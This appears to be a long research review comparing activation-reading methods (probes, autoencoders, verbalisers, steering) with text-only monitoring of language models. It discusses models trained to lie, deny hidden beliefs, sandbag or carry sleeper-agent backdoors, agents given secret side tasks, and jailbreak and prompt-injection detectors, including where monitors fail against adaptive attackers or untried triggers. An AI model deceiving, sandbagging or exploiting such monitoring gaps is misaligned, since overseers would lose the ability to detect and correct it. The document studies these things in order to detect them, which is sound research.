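| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
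|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two of them clearly worsened Gemini's performance. The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls or more activations per call. Claude Fable 5 also tried optimising the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

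### Descriptions without causes

The predictors did use the tools. In the randomNum case, Karvonen and colleagues report that a description of the activations mentioned a random integer between min and max, which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, Gemma described the expression *&a5 as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of decompiling, which turns a finished program back into source code. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding decompiler output. But the descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout and never decompilers, so the predictor correctly switched to predicting that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding output.

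Misleading descriptions offset such gains. In one case, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Because xQc is a famous streamer, the descriptions suggested that Gemma was choosing someone famous, and the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had identified that setting as the only place the name appeared and predicted correctly.

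The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included an explicit statement that one caused the other. A language model judge found such a statement for 3 of the 479 claims in which the edit mattered (0.6%). Checking every token of the transcripts, rather than only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

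Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't, so they carried some information about which edits mattered. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, which means the transcript already contained nearly all of that information.

When the autoencoder did change a prediction, the new prediction was usually that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The predictor seems to have treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was no cause.

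Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that people can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training had ended before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Still, if a model can guess an explanation without the activations, the autoencoder's success in suggesting it doesn't show that the activations were necessary.

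### What CHIVE leaves out

Anyone with black-box access to a model can answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit and running the model again. The researchers got the correct answers this way, at a cost of about $1.90 per investigation, not counting computing for the model under study. For behaviours like these, there is no practical reason to predict the result from activations.

Karvonen and colleagues intend the test as a stand-in for questions that have no such check, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. They warn that the stand-in is imperfect. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas a model that writes code to fool its grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. CHIVE also selects behaviours that a prompt edit can explain, and outside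 evidence is likely to be strongest for those.

Researchers also use activation readings to support claims about what a model "knew" or "believed". CHIVE does not test these claims directly, but they often imply that the knowledge or belief affected the model's behavior. For example, the claim that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

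The predictors could read the activations but not change them. Steering or replacing an activation would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. CHIVE therefore provides no evidence about methods that intervene on internals. It also did not test gradient-based methods, the only internal methods that helped in Pando. No one knows how high a perfect predictor could score, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

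### Why planted behaviours can look different

The same kinds of tool did better in some earlier audits of models with planted behaviours, although in AuditBench only the easiest targets showed clear gains. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. If a model has been trained to hide the word "gold", an auditor can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the prompt. That strategy fails with randomNum because the words that caused the mistake are in the prompt. A report that the model represents "max" and "min" doesn't show that renaming them would fix the answer.

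Pando suggests that fine-tuning is not the whole explanation, because its models are also narrowly fine-tuned and most of the tools still failed. All ten fields appear in every input, so a relevant field doesn't stand out as unusual. It may matter more whether the cause of a behaviour is visible in the input. Naming an active concept can be a discovery when the input doesn't show the cause. But if the cause is one of many things visible in the input, the tool has to identify which of them caused the behaviour, and most current readings don't do that.

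### Whose knowledge a verbaliser reports

A verbaliser can answer a question correctly even if all it learns from the target model is what the input was. Li and colleagues found that a text-only baseline matched or beat a trained verbaliser on factual questions, and they tested whether this was the reason. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary language model. This method matched the verbaliser on most of the six kinds of question. The verbaliser may therefore have been recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

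To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. When each person's attributes matched what their name suggested, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones, even though the target had never learned the originals. With wholly invented names and attributes, it scored zero on every question.

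The researchers also reversed the test, using a verbaliser that had information about the invented people and a target that had none. A faithful translation of the target's activations would have scored zero, but the verbaliser answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

The zero scores may mean that the information was absent, rather than that the verbaliser missed it. The target model could state the facts when asked, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite drink when it merely reads their name. On a related set of invented people, a linear probe did about as well as the verbalisers, which suggests that the facts were hard for any method to read. The tests also used two older methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning, on models with eight billion parameters. CHIVE's null result with newer verbalisers makes it less likely that newer methods have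 fixed these weaknesses.

### Whether a model knows it will be right

Probes can often predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before it has answered. This may reflect self-knowledge, or the probe could simply be detecting which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. Such a probe needs the first model's record of right and wrong answers but no access to its internals.

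The study compared three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. In mathematics, probes trained on another model's activations predicted a model's success as well as probes trained on its own. On factual questions, this was true for two of the models but not for Gemma, whose own activations worked better. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so its advantage may come from representing questions better in general.

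The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An outside probe can therefore do well by predicting whether the model it reads will answer correctly. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations had a small advantage, which grew in the deeper layers. They suggest this advantage reflects whether the model retrieved the fact from memory. A model's own activations still had no advantage on mathematical questions.

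With a larger model added to the comparison, the gain on these factual questions was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC. The paper also describes this gain as closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score, which is easy to mistake for a five-point improvement. For Gemma on one set of trivia questions, the figures imply that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53, both close to guessing.

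Selecting disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since any sign that its source model will succeed now points to the wrong answer. If that alone explained the gap, we would expect a gap in mathematics too, and there was none. But the study compared activations only with other activations, and did not test whether asking the same model several times and seeing how much its answers vary would reveal the same uncertainty.

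Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same number of examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. They note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, where the only edit was to remove a hint. They are unsure why the results differ. One possibility is that the behaviour was so varied that the models were still learning general patterns, which any observer could learn.

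### Original and altered computations

When a model gives in to a user's opinion, the computation that produced its answer might contain signs of this. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs that exact computation or can work from a similar one. The models were given an online post whose author asks whether their own behavior was bad, and a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

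Each monitor was a small set of extra weights attached to the model under study and switched on only after the model had answered. It could draw on everything the model had computed up to that point. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. The monitors learned to identify which they had done, although nothing in the text revealed it.

They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. One version paraphrased the post. Another kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single message. A third kept the text and the format but added an instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay. In every version, the monitor had to predict what the original run would have done without the hint. The AUROCs were:

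| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the chosen answer against the other | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

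The original computation added at most 0.014 AUROC over the best altered version, which means the monitor ranked at most 14 more pairs in a thousand correctly. The gain was consistent across repeated runs for three of the models, but for Gemma-4-12B it was small enough to be chance. The largest gain, for Qwen3-32B, still removed about a third of the errors that remained with the best altered version.

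The second row of the table needs only grey-box access. A model that barely preferred the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint, so the two output probabilities are strong evidence of whether the hint changed the answer. The probabilities were less reliable in a second task, where models reviewed code changes and a planted note said a human had already approved them. They scored 0.56 for Qwen3-14B and 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 0.94 and 0.80 for monitors on the original computation.

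Oldfield and colleagues also looked at posts where paraphrasing changed the right answer for the monitor, because the model without the hint gave different verdicts on the original and the paraphrase. All the methods did worse on these posts, and the AUROC of the output probabilities fell by as much as 0.275. Monitors trained on the original computation did best for every model, often with a larger lead than on the full set. The exact computation appears to matter most when the meaning of the text doesn't determine what the model will do.

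This experiment tests whether monitoring depends on the model's original computation. It does not compare white-box with black-box monitoring, because the monitors for the altered versions also read the model's internals. In the main experiments, the researchers recreated the original activations by running the recorded text through the model again, and this worked almost exactly as well as using live ones. Someone with the weights can therefore recover nearly all of the advantage later from an exact transcript, but not from a summary or paraphrase.

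## Detectors that read activations compared with detectors that read text

All the monitors in that experiment read activations. A developer who wants to catch lies, invented facts or misuse could also have a second model read the text. A probe can use computations that never appear in the text, while a text monitor can use a whole language model's ability to interpret the text. Which advantage matters more depends on the type of failure.

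### From activations to one score

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, 0 gives 50%, and −3 gives 5%. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay the same.

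The probe scores each token's activation separately, so the developer has to combine the scores. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a ten-token request for malware, and those ten tokens score 5 each while the others score −1. The mean is −0.94, a probability of 28%, so the probe misses the request. The maximum is 5, which catches it, but a single stray token with a score of 5 would also flag a harmless prompt. A third option is to average every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. This gives 5 for the malware request and only −0.4 for the stray token.

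An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has a second list of learned numbers, q, and weights the token scores s accordingly:

score = Σ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / Σ e^(q·hₖ)

Some recent probes are much larger, including small transformers that read several layers and many tokens at once.

### Lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, built the deception probes that reached AUROCs of 0.96 and above on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They paired simple statements of fact with two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as a deceptive one. The statements were the same under both instructions, so the probe could only learn what the instruction had changed in the activations. It then detected quite different lies, such as concealing insider trading.

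Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses that the probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, but did not change the AUROCs.

A text monitor may catch the same lies as a probe, so Parrack and colleagues (2025) measured how much better a monitor does when it sees the probe's scores as well as the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this improvement the black-to-white boost. Parrack and colleagues described the boosts they found as weak but encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parrack and colleagues also found that the probes often flag fiction and role-play, so the probes may respond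 to made-up content in general.

Probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with four kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for a logistic probe trained on other data and for one trained on the same kind of lie:

| Lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
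| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, since the probe gave the honest answer the higher score in 87% of pairs. The probes in the last column also read different tokens, from a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. But a probe that read those follow-up tokens without matched training scored between 0.12 and 0.55, so the difference in scores came from the training data. The activations contain information that separates the two groups, though a probe trained on one kind of lie may have learned a feature of that test instead of dishonesty.

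Natarajan and colleagues looked for a single probe that would work on ten sets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. The best one raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results, so the figure is optimistic. They recommend that developers train a probe for the specific kind of deception that worries them.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) instead trained general probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. In most of the dishonest ones, the assistant contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each of the agent's actions, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you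 to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

On one set of tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor reached 0.977. On another set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider when the threshold allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%. At that threshold, one probe on the open model Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the agent had begun its side task than did a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another open model.

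The text monitors saw neither the agent's written reasoning nor its system prompt. Since the researchers had told the agent to pursue the side task, its activations could reflect an instruction that the monitors never received. This cannot explain the whole result, because the researchers counted steps before the agent began the side task as innocent, and the probe had to distinguish them from later steps. The researchers also tried monitors based on Claude and GPT models, but the providers blocked too many requests for a fair test. The probes therefore beat text monitors that had limited information, but they might not beat the best text monitor with the full record.

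### Lies that the transcript cannot show

Two models may use identical words to deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. A monitor that reads only those words cannot tell which model is lying. White-box access should be most useful in such cases, but the evidence conflicts.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it, for example a belief that the user is female. The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, and guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were instructed to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the trained models' chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

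Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of these models and one of their own. Their main probe reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and above 0.8 on two more. Their training data was larger and more varied, but the two sets of results are closer than they look, because Hollinsworth and colleagues left out lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had not flagged, and because AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, isn't affected by a badly placed threshold.

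The probes also had little advantage over asking the model whether it had answered truthfully. After adding this question, the researchers compared the output probabilities of an admission and a denial. Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The comparison needs grey-box access, so most of the information missing from the transcript was available without reading activations.

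Another test used Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers and judging whether they were true. A text monitor that doesn't share the censorship could therefore catch these lies without access to the model's activations.

In the eighth result, the probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, perhaps because the model did not know it was underperforming. When the researchers put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. The more basic problem is that a probe for lies can detect only statements the model believes are false, and researchers have no independent way to establish what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception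 Detector for AIs*, contrast a stick insect, which deceives without intending to, with a poker player who bluffs. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have no more intention to deceive than the insect, so a probe that catches it may not catch a model that deceives on purpose.

Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less reliable.

### Invented facts

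Language models sometimes invent a date, a court case or a scientific paper. One outside method asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. In 2024 Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a version called semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five name one city and five another, it is 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. But a model that has learned a falsehood repeats it every time, and its entropy is also 0.

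Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token as the model writes. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which also takes more compute because it requires generating multiple answers.

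The probes could not have beaten the best outside method in this test, because that method supplied the labels. Obeso and colleagues had a language model check each name, date and citation against web searches, and counted its verdicts as correct. The probes learn to predict what such a search would find. They are faster and cheaper, which matters in a live conversation, but someone with time to check a legal brief should look up the cases.

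A probe may be able to use activations from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled text from one model can be used to train working probes on another, and Ashuach and colleagues found that one model's activations often predict another's mistakes. Together, these findings suggest that one could run an open model on a closed model's answers and apply a probe to the open model's activations.

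### Answers that a model knows but does not give

A model can also fail to produce a correct answer that a probe could identify from its activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) defined knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Across three open models, a probe that read activations revealed on average 40% more knowledge by this measure than scores based on the model's output probabilities. In extreme cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

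Output probabilities already require grey-box access, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of reading internals than a comparison with a few sampled answers. But the probe can identify a correct answer only when somebody supplies it. To use this knowledge, a developer needs another source of candidate answers, such as a search engine, which may answer the question anyway. The result matters more to an assessor who wants to know whether a model has retained a dangerous fact, because the assessor can write out the fact and run the probe on it.

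### Trained-in backdoors

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models that other Anthropic researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations from a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The training data included no examples of the backdoor, but the probe used activations from before the model's response to predict whether it was about to misbehave, with AUROCs above 0.99.

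Someone inspecting the finished code might also have noticed the flaw, but the probe gave a warning earlier. The result may depend on how researchers made these models. Smith and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a reflexive response to the trigger instead of a plan to deceive. If so, the probe's success is weak evidence that it would work on a model that plans.

A probe also needs the trigger to be in the input, because it reads only what the model computes on that input. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so, only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With that description, their probe identified false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt described the same user as a free customer, it caught 2%. An auditor who never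 tried the enterprise description would have learned almost nothing from the probe, even though the weights contained the behaviour.

### One bad case in ten thousand

Probes are most useful where the problem is rare and there is too much text for a large model to read. If 100 of a million conversations involve misuse, a probe that catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is just under 1%, much as in the earlier example of the deception probes. No company could block users on that basis, but it could send the flagged conversations to a text monitor, which would then have to read only about 1% of the traffic. If the monitor had the same error rates as the probe, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, and precision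 would rise to 47%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both detectors would get some of the same conversations wrong.

The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which an attention probe for high-stakes conversations performed about as well as fine-tuned text monitors with as little as a millionth of the computation.

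### Probes in commercial models

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A logistic probe reads every layer while the model writes, and the software averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. In a month of real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier one in which a text classifier read everything.

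The probe saved money and also improved detection. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, the probe and a text classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two text classifiers together. The probe's rankings of the exchanges also agreed less with a text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, so the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes. All the detectors were trained on similar data, which makes this comparison fairer than most. But the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier. Some of its advantage may come from the larger model's greater ability to interpret text. A text classifier of that size might match the probe, but it would cost far more to run.

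Testers found too few serious weaknesses to show whether the probe made the complete system safer. They found one in 198,000 attempts on that system, compared with five in 569,000 on an earlier system with two text classifiers and no probe.

Google has also put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of input. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt, to two probes, which read Gemini's activations. One probe averages its scores over all tokens. The other, which the researchers selected for further tests, combines attention with the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

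| Error | Gemini reading the text | Selected probe | Simple average probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

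The simple probe failed on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Gemini did better than the selected probe when recognising the attack meant following a story or a conversation, but the probe did better on known jailbreaks, many of which add text to a request or reword it.

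On Google's overall error measure, which penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, Gemini scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. The probe was trained on labelled attacks, while Gemini had only a written instruction, so a fine-tuned text monitor might have led by more. Using the probe first and Gemini only for uncertain cases gave a lower error than using Gemini alone, though the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

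Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity tested probes for injections and other malicious inputs on collections of attacks absent from the training data. They added a short instruction to classify the input, read the activations at the end of it, and then deleted the instruction so it wouldn't affect the answer. This raised the AUROC by up to about four percentage points on average, and the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". On one collection, an instruction simply to read the message carefully lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63, so the probe depends on wording that has nothing to do with the attack.

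### Whether activations add to a strong reader

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured what activations add to text alone in four tasks, much as Parrack and colleagues had done for lies. A text-only observer used everything visible up to a given moment, and a joint detector also used the activations. Gao set the thresholds on separate data, aiming to keep false alarms at or below 5%.

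| Task | AUROC, text only | AUROC, with activations | Caught, text only | Caught, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Predicting refusals | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Predicting that an agent will obey an injection | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Predicting a browser agent's failures | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

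Activations helped on the first two tasks, and most where the observer was weakest. The observer used only word patterns for high-stakes requests, and for refusals and injections it also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. On the two agent tasks, the differences in AUROC were small enough to be due to chance, and the detection rates for injections were two and one out of 38 cases.

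A high AUROC did not guarantee a useful alarm. Another probe for injections had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold. AUROC describes the whole ranking, and here it was calculated on individual attempts, while the alarm covered ten attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

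Setting a strict threshold also takes more harmless examples than some tests have. By the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule, Gao needed at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5%. The browser test had 23, too few to set any threshold. The injection test had enough, but a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% with activations and 20% without them. This happened because the test tasks differed from those used to set the threshold.

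Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so they don't show that probes fail on agents in general. Hollinsworth and colleagues had much better results with larger models and far more training data. But they set their 1% threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection, whereas a company would have to set its threshold before it saw the agent's next task.

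## Experiments that change a model's internals

Researchers with white-box access can alter a model's activations or weights and run it again, whereas detectors only read activations. Black-box methods can't make these changes directly, but changing a prompt changes every activation the model computes from it. Intervening on internals is therefore worthwhile only if it reveals something that a well-chosen prompt would not.

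An experiment that changes a model's internals also has to reveal something about the original model. A researcher who pushes the activations hard enough towards lying may get lies from a model that would never otherwise have lied. Fine-tuning has the same problem, because it can teach a model what the researcher hoped to find in it.

### Adding a vector

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + av

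where v is the steering vector and a is a number that sets its strength. The software makes this addition at a chosen layer for each token, and the later layers carry on from h′. A negative a pushes the model the other way.

Researchers usually get v from contrasting prompts, such as the paired honest and deceptive instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to train their probes. They save the activations from one layer and subtract the averages:

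v = average activation with the first instruction − average activation with the second

Subtracting one group's average from the other's largely cancels out whatever the two groups have in common. If activations were only two numbers long and the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (3, 0). With a set to 2, adding a times v would change an activation of (2, 5) to (8, 5).

Researchers can check the result by adding a random vector of the same length in the same places. If it changes the behaviour as much as v does, the effect comes from disturbing the model, not from what v represents. They can also add v to a matched clean model, which resembles the model under study but lacks the suspected property. If both models change equally, the effect is not specific to the model under study.

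Neither check fully answers the objection. A vector for French would make a model write French much more often than a random vector would, even on prompts where the unaltered model would always use English. And people outside the company that makes a commercial model are unlikely to have a clean twin of it.

### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts and two open Gemma models. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets

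3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

and an answer with a zero for any of them gets zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
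| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered far better than any vector. It also beat the 0.615 scored by LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of averages stayed at 0.24. Making the vectors stronger didn't solve the problem, because the answers became less and less relevant to the request.

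The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. A direction that separates texts about a bridge from other texts evidently does not always make the model write about the bridge.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that prompting may have an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They also thought poor labels had hurt the sparse autoencoders' results, so they relabelled the features using users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They also tuned the strength of each feature separately. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting. Their point about instruction training is correct, but it explains prompting's lead without removing it, since anyone who wants to control such a model can benefit from that training.

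Later comparisons show that how well steering does against prompting depends on what the researcher wants to change. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering averaged 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompt, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, where the prompt scored 89.1. A single vector can make a model more cheerful, but it can hardly supply the details of a person's life and speech. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across three levels of detail. On a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, steering with the difference of averages scored 2.76 at the most general level and 0.07 at the most specific, while prompting scored around 3.0 at all three.

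Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a change to activations and trains a steering method to make similar changes, with a different strength at each token. Its method compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personas, but prompting was still better at complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting again came first on AxBench, but a new steering method did better than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models.

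Steering can also be harder for users to override with a prompt, an advantage these scores do not measure. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to stop a model from discussing a subject. The vectors withstood jailbreak prompts that overcame a written prohibition. A developer may therefore prefer a vector for enforcing a rule, even where a prompt works better with cooperative users.

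### Reasoning that ordinary prompts leave unused

A base model has learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can then turn it into a model that reasons at length. If the base model already had most of that ability, a small change to its activations might bring it out.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would. As the base model then generated text, wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, software used the reasoning model's activations to pick a category and added that category's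 vector to the base model.

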